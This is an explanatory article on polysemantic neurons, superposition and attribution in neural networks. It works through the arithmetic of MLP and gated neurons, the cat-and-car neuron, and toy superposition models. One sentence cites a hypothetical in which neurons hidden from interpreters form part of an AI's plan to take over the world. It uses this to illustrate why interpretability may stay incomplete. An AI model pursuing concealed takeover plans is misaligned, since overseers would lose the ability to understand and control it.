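# Why neurons and weights in neural networks serve several purposes, and what that does to attribution

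## Neurons, weights and activations in a multilayer perceptron

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error of its outputs, and adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Nobody decides what any individual weight is for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. They initially hoped that each neuron, the smallest working part of the network, would stand for one recognisable thing.

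Many neurons do not seem to have a single job. Researchers keep finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common, and a single weight can take part in many computations. Both facts make attribution, or assigning responsibility for an output to parts of the network, difficult. Whether neurons in current language models lack a single job has been in dispute since October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most of them have one main job. The dispute depends on what a neuron is and what it could mean for one to have a job, so this section starts with the arithmetic.

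### One layer, neuron by neuron

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, takes a list of numbers x (a vector) and turns it into another list y in two steps:

h = σ(W_in x + b)

y = W_out h

W_in and W_out are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants called biases. σ is a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number in its input separately. The best known is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers in h are the activations.

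A neuron is one entry of h together with its row of W_in, its bias, its nonlinearity and its column of W_out. The layer takes the dot product of x and the row, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, so the result is large when x points the same way as the row. The bias and nonlinearity turn this result into the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies the column by the activation to get the neuron's contribution to the output, and the output y is the sum of the contributions from all the neurons.

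Take a layer with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and two outputs.

| Neuron | Reads | Bias | Writes | Activation at x = (2, 1) | Activation at x = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 2) | 2 | 2 |

For x = (2, 1), neuron 3 computes 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the output is 1·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 3) + 2·(−1, 2) = (−1, 4). For x = (1, 2), the output is (−2, 7). The weights are the same both times and only the activations differ. Neuron 3 contributes all of the 4 in the first case and 4 of the 7 in the second, so attribution at this last step only requires reading each neuron's term in the sum. These terms don't show what neuron 3 was responding to, because its activation is 2 on both inputs.

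### Where the layer sits in a language model

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a sum over layers:

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r⁽⁰⁾ is the token's initial vector, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of layer i's MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

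In the layer equations, x is the residual stream (after a rescaling step) and y is what the MLP adds back to it. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a neuron in an early layer can write a direction that neurons many layers later read. Every neuron in the model writes into the same limited set of coordinates. One can also skip the later layers and compare a neuron's output column with the vector the model uses to score a given token. If the two point the same way, a positive activation directly raises that token's score.

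### Gated neurons and their poles

A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its output column. Most current models use a different kind of neuron. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced the first half of the MLP with a product of two separate projections of the input, adapting the gated linear unit of Dauphin and colleagues. The most successful variant, SwiGLU, is now standard. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and adds that the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood. Google's Gemma models use a closely related variant.

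Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, write out what a single one adds to the residual stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

The neuron now has two input vectors. Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smoothed ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, brings large negative ones close to zero, and never falls below about −0.28. The first factor thus acts as a gate, open when w_gate · x is well above zero and nearly closed when it is well below. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron's activation, which is the product of the two factors, can too.

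| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Gate value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

A neuron with an activation of 5.28 adds a multiple of w_out, and at −5.28 it adds the opposite vector. If the first raises a token's score, the second lowers it. The inputs that produce the two activations may have little in common. Some researchers therefore count neuron poles, which *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines as each sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata's estimates, for instance, are shares of poles. The labels "positive" and "negative" are a convention, since reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged.

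A neuron's main effect can come from its negative activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w_out. Anyone who looked only at its strongest positive activations would miss this. The pattern is more general in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, places most of a neuron's downstream influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd.

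Two poles may still be too few, because each pole combines two of the table's four rows. Gerstner and Schütze looked at a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output column matches the token "again" and whose two input vectors both match the opposite of "again". An open gate and a negative second factor accounted for 67.7% of its activations, although the similarity of the input vectors would suggest that the two readings usually share a sign and make the activation positive. The contexts where "again" was a plausible next word, such as right after "once", appeared when both readings were negative, which was 17.34% of the total. Those activations belong to the positive pole, but so do the positive activations with an open gate, which showed no obvious pattern. This is only one neuron, chosen to demonstrate the tool, but it shows that "one job per pole" and "one job per sign combination"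 are different claims.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by comparing the direction each one writes with the directions it reads. A neuron manipulates what it detects if its output direction resembles one of its input directions, and writes something new if its output direction is at right angles to them. This is a useful first sorting, but weights alone can mislead, because how often each case occurs depends on the text the model processes.

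### Features as directions

Counting a neuron's jobs requires a unit, and the usual one is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as a feature just as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network might pick up a regularity in chemistry that no human has noticed yet. Or it could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which is the definition they prefer, though they admit it is slightly circular. In a review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead define features as units of representation that do not break down into simpler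 independent ones. None of these four definitions is enough to determine what counts as one feature in a particular case, which causes some of the later disagreement over how many neurons represent more than one feature.

Researchers agree more on how networks store features. Their working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction that can be added and subtracted. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect features to be stored as directions. A neuron begins with a dot product,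 so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step, while recovering a feature stored in a more complicated way would take extra layers. The feature itself can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input text, since only the step from feature to activation vector has to be linear.

For example, suppose two neurons, whose activations may have either sign, represent feature A as the direction (1, 1) and feature B as the direction (1, −1). If A is present with strength 3 and B with strength 1, the activations are 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (4, 2). Half the sum of the two activations is exactly A's strength, 3, and half their difference is exactly B's, 1. Neither strength can be determined from one neuron alone, because the first neuron's activation would also be 4 if A were at 4 and B at 0, or A at 0 and B at 4.

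### Local and distributed codes

The network could instead put A on the first neuron and B on the second. This would be a local code, with one neuron per concept, which is what people hoped for when they first expected neurons to be readable. The code in the example is a distributed representation, an idea that Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Smolensky developed in the 1980s. Each concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron is part of the patterns for many concepts. Arora and colleagues credit Smolensky's 1986 work with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to individual neurons.

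A distributed code can represent more concepts than a local code with the same number of neurons. Four neurons in a local code represent four concepts. If each concept is instead represented by a pair of active neurons, the same four neurons can represent six concepts, because there are six possible pairs. But different combinations of concepts can then produce the same activations. All four neurons are active when the concepts for neurons 1 and 2 and neurons 3 and 4 occur together, and also when the concepts for neurons 1 and 3 and neurons 2 and 4 do. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition. A distributed code does not require superposition. In the example with A and B, both neurons were mixed even though there were only two features for two neurons and no information was lost.

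### What training rewards, and what the nonlinearity singles out

The loss, the error that training lowers, depends only on the network's outputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on every input therefore get the same loss, even if the neurons are easy to interpret in one and hard to interpret in the other. This means that training does not directly reward the network for giving each concept its own neuron. If such a local code appears, it must be because it improves the outputs or because something in the architecture or the training algorithm produces it.

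Elhage and colleagues point out that if every word embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings are multiplied by M⁻¹, the model behaves identically even though the coordinates of the embeddings have changed. The individual coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own, and any other set of axes would work as well. They call this a non-privileged basis, and they count the residual stream as another example.

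The hidden layer of an MLP is different because of the nonlinearity σ. Suppose the inputs to a pair of ReLU neurons are (1, −1). ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we instead apply the matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, a − b) before ReLU and its inverse afterwards, the inputs become (0, 2), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the inverse returns (1, −1). The output has changed, so this is a different network. The changes that do preserve a ReLU layer's function in general are reordering the neurons, and multiplying a neuron's input by a positive factor while dividing its output by the same factor. Neither mixes two neurons together. The neuron axes are therefore built into the function that the layer computes, and the hidden layer has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis.

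Features might align with the neuron axes because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, setting its output to zero when its input is below a threshold. If a neuron carries one feature, the threshold can filter out weak evidence for that feature without affecting others. If it carries two, the strength of one can determine whether the other gets over the threshold, and later layers have to compensate for the interference.

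Arora and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in Llama 3.1 8B. Using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, they ranked the network's units by their estimated effect on the choice between, say, "is" and "are". They then kept the top-ranked units, set the others to their average values, and measured how many they had to keep to preserve the model's preference. They needed about a hundred times as many units when the units were the coordinates of the MLP outputs, y, as when they were the neuron activations, h. Since y is just h multiplied by a fixed matrix, the gap must come from the choice of axes. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap.

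*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the coordinates of the residual stream have some special significance in practice, although in theory they should have none. The paper tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm commonly used to adjust the weights, which rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. Training can therefore favour particular axes even where neither the loss nor the architecture does.

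A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what an individual neuron represents, but it does not guarantee that the neuron represents a single feature. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons match a single feature, such as a curve at a particular angle. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such neurons seemed to be rare in large language models.

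## What counts as a polysemantic neuron

A neuron is usually called monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this definition but does not treat it as formal, because nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a neuron against. Researchers rely on proxies, such as the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly or the tokens whose scores it raises, and different proxies can lead them to classify the same neuron differently.

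In practice, a researcher runs the network on a dataset, keeps the inputs that activate the neuron above some threshold, describes what the neuron responds to or does on those inputs, and merges descriptions that seem closely related. The neuron is polysemantic if more than one description remains. The result depends on the dataset, the range of activations, whether the researcher describes what makes the neuron fire or what it writes, and how related two meanings must be to count as one. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement of a neuron and still disagree about whether it is polysemantic.

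### Strong and weak activations

Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds to the Titanic. It also responds weakly to stories of other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Each of these neurons has one meaning if only strong activations count, but a strict judge could find several if weak ones count too. Cammarata thinks that including weak activations mostly adds related meanings and seldom makes a neuron impossible to understand.

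Even a researcher who studies only a neuron's strongest activations has to choose a threshold, and two thresholds that both fit that description can select very different sets of tokens. Suppose a neuron's largest activation over a million tokens is 10, and only 200 tokens bring it above 5. Studying everything above half the maximum means looking at those 200 tokens, while studying the top 1% means looking at 10,000, of which 9,800 have activations of 5 or less.

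Leaving out the weak activations is reasonable if the network makes little use of them. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs each time the model ran raised its loss by 2.9%. The model therefore seems to rely mostly on the strong activations, which were also easier to describe precisely. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so removing a weak activation that is decisive in some rare situation would barely change it.

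Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of features meant to replace neurons, but these features also become less specific as they activate more weakly. The LessWrong post *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* looks at ratings of such features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies it). Its author would trust the features only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and points out that few activations are that strong. A fair comparison would therefore judge neurons and dictionary features on the same part of their activation range, because judging only one of them on its strongest activations would favor it.

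### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

The Titanic neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions. When Cammarata examined these cases, he found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool that flagged them had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a similar case, since it adds the same name in two unrelated contexts. Shone and Dunlap note that the automated description of when it fires does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single function if judged by its output. A neuron could also do the opposite, firing in one kind of context and raising the scores of several unrelated tokens.

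Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they write, and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could also add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, for instance through its two poles. Those cases would not count toward the 1%, but the neuron could still be polysemantic by the usual definition. The 1% is also a share of cases rather than neurons, so it does not follow that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

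Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive them and which later neurons use the neuron's output. Two passages that look unrelated can then belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way. These modes seem like a better guide to what the network is doing than the topic of the text, but the question becomes how many computational roles a neuron has, not how many subjects it responds to. A person reading the passages for a neuron with one mode might still see several subjects.

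### The dataset

Researchers can find only those meanings of a neuron that occur in the text they give the model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the standard demonstration. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, and looked for a pattern. The sentences from one dataset often suggested a single simple concept, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different concept for the same neuron. The researchers attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of the sentences that English allows.

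This error makes neurons look more specialized than they are. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting neurons into narrower subunits, describes three neurons in a small Gemma model that would be easy to misjudge. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Someone who tested the third neuron only on mathematics papers might reasonably conclude that it detects notation. An automated score would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because this neuron scored 0.93 for interpretability, the highest of the three.

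Rare meanings are easy to miss even in a broad dataset. If one in a thousand of a neuron's strong activations has a second meaning, a random sample of 20 will miss it about 98% of the time. Tigges and colleagues document a neuron that responds to Colorado and has a rare "Tornado" mode.

More data can also suggest that a neuron that looked polysemantic responds to a single property. Two groups of inputs may seem unrelated until the researcher sees examples that fall between them, or a third kind of example that shares a property with both. Cammarata claims essentially this happened with the cat-and-car neuron.

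### Shared words and shared meanings

The hardest part of identifying a polysemantic neuron is deciding when two meanings are related enough to count as one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that can recur across contexts, and allows for concepts that humans have no words for. But it also describes polysemantic neurons as responding to concepts that appear unrelated "from a human perspective". These statements conflict when a neuron responds to a single concept that humans lack, because a human judge will call that neuron polysemantic.

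The overlooked concept can be as simple as a word's spelling. If a neuron fires for "bank" in a sentence about lending and again in a sentence about a river, a researcher who compares the topics will find two unrelated meanings. The neuron may just be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, set out to measure how often this happens. They built pairs of sentences that varied the word and the meaning separately:

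| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, in two sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which human annotators have marked the sense of each word. The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses, recorded the MLP activations at each target word, and measured how similar the activations were within each pair of sentences. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar in pairs that shared only a word than in pairs that shared only a meaning.

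They express the result as a ratio. Suppose that sharing a word adds W to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds M, and that the two effects simply add up, which their checks broadly support. Their ratio is then

R_lex = (W − M) / (W + M)

The ratio is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally and 1 if only the word matters. In LLaMA-2-70B it was 0.45, which means the word accounted for nearly three quarters of the combined effect. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%.

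Ait Hou and Hwa looked for individual GPT-2 neurons that fire reliably for a particular word. About 67% of these neurons barely distinguished between the word's senses, and only 0.1% distinguished between them strongly. They accept that such neurons may be doing something useful, but argue that the neurons are not evidence that the network has compressed unrelated concepts into one neuron.

That claim seems right, but the study doesn't show that most apparent polysemanticity is an artifact of word form. When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged as polysemantic. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covered only the top 50 word detectors for each word.

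The evidence that the effect arises inside the MLPs is also weaker than the paper suggests. Ait Hou and Hwa propose that a higher ratio in the MLPs than in the token embeddings would show that the network had not simply inherited the effect from its input. The embeddings gave ratios of 0.71 to 0.88, while GPT-2's layers start at 0.74 and go down from there, so at most the early layers could pass this test. A more natural reading is that the word's identity comes in with the token and later layers give more weight to its meaning.

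A neuron that responds to the word "bank" in both its financial and river senses is monosemantic if a spelling counts as a feature. If only meanings count, it has two features and is polysemantic.

Cammarata, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, found a stranger case in a frontier language model. The neuron mostly fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". A researcher who had not decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali would have recorded three unrelated meanings.

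### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (2020), an introduction to studying networks through their neurons and connections by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, but one can ask what a neuron responds to just as in other networks.

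Their main evidence was feature visualization. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image shows something the neuron responds to strongly. The images for this neuron contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron was detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images showed such specific parts of each.

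Cammarata now thinks they were wrong. In a passage thezvi quotes, he recalls opening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spending a few seconds considering what one thing they might all be. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. He also recommends, in general, trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

The new reading accounts for images that have nothing to do with cats or cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a long Chinese account of the essay, lists the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat among the images that activate the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its summed input, but InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the activation cannot go negative and the neuron outputs zero for them, as it does for any other image below the threshold. Hindustan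 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata's reported explanation for why feature visualization showed whiskers is that the method searches for whatever raises the activation most, and it takes shortcuts. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so bits of whisker and fur get into the synthetic image even when the neuron does not specifically detect them. Cammarata's team therefore constrained the method to follow the activations that real images produce, and also studied what suppresses the neuron most.

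If this explanation is correct, it removes the 2020 paper's reason for rejecting a shared property, but it doesn't show that the property is a V shape. The flames and the fireboat are better evidence for that, because a neuron that detected cat faces, cat legs and car fronts wouldn't be expected to respond to them. Round faces, particularly those of cats, are informative for the same reason.

The label still needs to be more precise. A dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle, and many people would expect a detector of pointed shapes to respond to it. "V-shaped" also doesn't specify the V's angle, size or orientation, which all affect whether the label covers the cat legs on the original list. The most convincing test would be to give people only the description and ask them to predict the neuron's activation on images chosen without the V shape in mind.

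### How loose can one meaning be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports a further worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Its example is a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

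The objection about looseness is partly right, because almost any collection of images has something in common if the description is vague enough. "Things photographed in daylight" would cover many cats and cars, but nobody could use it to predict when the neuron fires. A single description is useful only if it rules things out. The V-shape reading does, so it is a fairly strong case for Cammarata.

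Cammarata's example of a neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself" is weaker. Each step is understandable, but "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", and the two ends of the chain have no textual property in common. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and treats the later meanings as offshoots of the first. A stricter judge would say that the neuron has two or three meanings and that we happen to know how it acquired them. The stricter standard requires all the inputs to share a property, while the looser one requires only that each group of inputs be related to a neighbouring group. The looser standard is much easier to meet, because a long enough chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything.

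Cammarata writes that the proportion of neurons with one job depends on what counts as "one thing", for example on whether closely related idioms in two languages count together. He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on the answer, and is more interested in why things share a neuron. In another passage, which thezvi quotes, he suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings.

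This is a fair reply if the question is whether people can study neurons directly. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to use a neuron as a detector, since "iy" and "do it yourself" would both activate it. In the companion paper, which came out 26 days after the essay, Tigges and colleagues make a more modest claim. They deny that every neuron means one thing and describe some as "genuinely polysemantic". They argue that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can capture.

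### Conjunctions, mixed selectivity and superposition

A neuron that detects a conjunction can look polysemantic when it isn't. Suppose that features A and B are each either absent (0) or present (1), and compare two ReLU neurons:

| A | B | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron in the third column responds to either feature, so it is polysemantic if A and B are unrelated. The neuron in the last column responds only when both are present. If A is "red" and B is "car", it detects red cars, which is a single condition with two parts. Both neurons activate most strongly when A and B occur together, so their strongest examples alone may not distinguish them, and one has to test A without B and B without A. The cat-and-car neuron fires for cat faces when there is no car in the picture, so it does not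 detect cats together with cars.

Neuroscientists use a broader term, mixed selectivity, when a neuron's response depends on more than one variable in an experiment. A neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex might respond both to the picture on a screen and to the rule the monkey has to follow. The third and last columns of the table both show mixed selectivity. It is linear in the third column, because the effects of A and B add up, and nonlinear in the last, because the effect of A depends on B. The experimenter chooses the variables beforehand, so applying the term doesn't require judging whether A and B are related in meaning.

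Mixed selectivity can be useful in a neural network or a brain. Suppose a later neuron has to detect when exactly one of A and B is present. No weighted sum of A and B gives 1 in those two cases and 0 in the others, but A + B − 2C does, where C is the conjunction neuron from the last column. A neuron that depends on several variables may therefore be doing part of a calculation, and its mixed response alone does not show that the network had too few neurons to give each variable its own.

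Superposition, the claim that a layer stores more features than it has neurons, is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several features. The two are easy to confuse, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier example of two features stored along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* distinguishes them, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* introduces polysemanticity together with superposition as its cause.

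Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, lists five reasons why a neuron might seem polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations based on those tools, bad learning by the network, recursive generalization and superposition. The first two can make a neuron look mixed when it is not. The other three can produce an actual mixture, but only superposition involves packing unrelated things into the same neurons because they rarely occur together.

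## Superposition: storing more features than neurons

Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, but features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If networks rely on superposition, polysemantic neurons are a by-product of successful training, because a network of the same size with one feature per neuron would make worse predictions.

Training should tend to produce overlapping feature directions when a layer has fewer dimensions than there are features that would improve the network's outputs, only a few of these features are active (nonzero) on any one input, and the network reads them back through a nonlinearity, which can remove small errors. Under these conditions, overlap lowers the loss because it lets the network use features it would otherwise have to ignore. It does little harm, since two overlapping features are seldom active together.

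### What the argument assumes

It seems fairly safe to assume that language models have fewer dimensions than features they could use. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models can recall facts about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A model that can use facts this rare could use an enormous number of features. But if a layer already has room for every feature that noticeably lowers the loss, the network gains little by adding more.

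Sparsity, the assumption that few features are active at once, fails for features that are present most of the time and can fail for features that tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons in the brain's visual system that represent spatial frequencies. White noise contains every frequency at once, so a code for it can't rely on most frequencies being absent.

The nonlinearity removes only some of the interference between features. ReLU sets negative errors to zero, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive ones too, but that bias shrinks the true signals. Interference remains if many small errors add up, or if the network uses the features through a purely linear step.

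A less obvious assumption is that neurons are the scarce resource. If a network used computation only for active neurons, it could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without extra computation, and superposition would lose most of its benefit. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this, since they skip most of their MLPs on each token, and Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no direct test of this prediction in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The missing test matters here because Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If the prediction is right, ordinary models could have more superposition than the one they studied.

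### Three features in two dimensions

Take three features, A, B and C, and a layer with two dimensions. Give the features these directions, which are 120° apart:

w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (−1/2, √3/2), w_C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

As before, the activation vector h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. We read the features back by taking the dot product of h with each direction and applying ReLU. This gives ReLU(Wᵀh), where W is the matrix whose columns are the three directions. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is −1/2.

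| Active at strength 1 | h | Wᵀh | ReLU(Wᵀh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only A is active, the interference on B and C is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is exact, whatever A's strength. When A and B are both active, each is read out at half its strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and h is the same as when none are active. Both coordinates of h are polysemantic, since the first depends on all three features and the second on B and C.

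If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that B or C is also active when A is active is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. The readout is therefore exact about 98% of the time that A is active.

One can compare this with giving A and B a dimension each and ignoring C. The best guess for C is then always its average, 0.01. Adding up the expected squared errors on all three features gives:

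| Code and readout | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| A and B have their own dimensions, C ignored | 0.0099 |
| Three overlapping directions, read by Wᵀh | 0.01515 |
| Three overlapping directions, read by ReLU(Wᵀh) | 0.00015 |

With ReLU, the overlapping code has about 65 times less error than the code that ignores C, but without ReLU it has more. No linear readout could make the overlapping code more accurate than ignoring C. Shi and colleagues explain that if n uncorrelated features have equal variance and the layer has m dimensions, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least (n − m) times that variance. Here that minimum is 0.0099, the same as the error from ignoring one feature.

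Sparsity matters as much as the nonlinearity. The advantage of the overlapping code shrinks as features become more common and disappears when each feature is active a third of the time.

The features also need similar strengths if they occur together. With A at 1 and B at 0.4, the dot products are 0.8 and −0.1, so the readout weakens A slightly and leaves later layers no sign that B was present.

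*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to store the red, green and blue components of a colour. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3) both end up at the point (1/3, 0), so no readout could tell them apart. But if at most two components are ever nonzero, every colour has its own point in the plane. The loss of half the signal when A and B occur together therefore comes from the simple readout. The information is still in h, and a more complicated readout could recover it exactly if it could rule out all three features being active.

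### What different readouts can recover

How many features a layer stores therefore depends partly on what reads it. Shi and colleagues have an even smaller example, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU readout takes ReLU(h) as its estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as its estimate of f₂. It is correct unless both features are active, when h is 0 and it misses both. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

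R² = 1 − p / (1 − p)

This is 89% when each feature is active a tenth of the time and 99% when each is active a hundredth of the time, and it approaches 100% as p approaches zero. The best linear readout recovers exactly 50% at every p, because half the variation in h comes from the other feature and a linear function of a single number can't separate the two. So a researcher looking for these features with a linear method might wrongly conclude that the layer barely represented them.

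The difference between recovering features with a linear map and searching for them is much larger in wide layers. If k features are active at once, a layer's width must grow nearly as fast as k² for a single linear map to recover every such combination. Searching for a small set of features that accounts for the activations requires a width only roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. This result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues caution that such methods are more powerful than their toy network, which has only one linear step and one nonlinearity.

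Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove guarantees for that kind of one-step ReLU readout. They assume each feature is either on or off, and ask only whether the readout identifies which ones are on. For suitably spread-out directions in m dimensions, the readout always succeeds if the number of active features is at most of order √m. If the active features are random, it succeeds with high probability up to order m / log n, where n is the total number of features. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 100 and 700 active features, ignoring constant factors. The proofs also need a small negative bias, which removes the positive interference.

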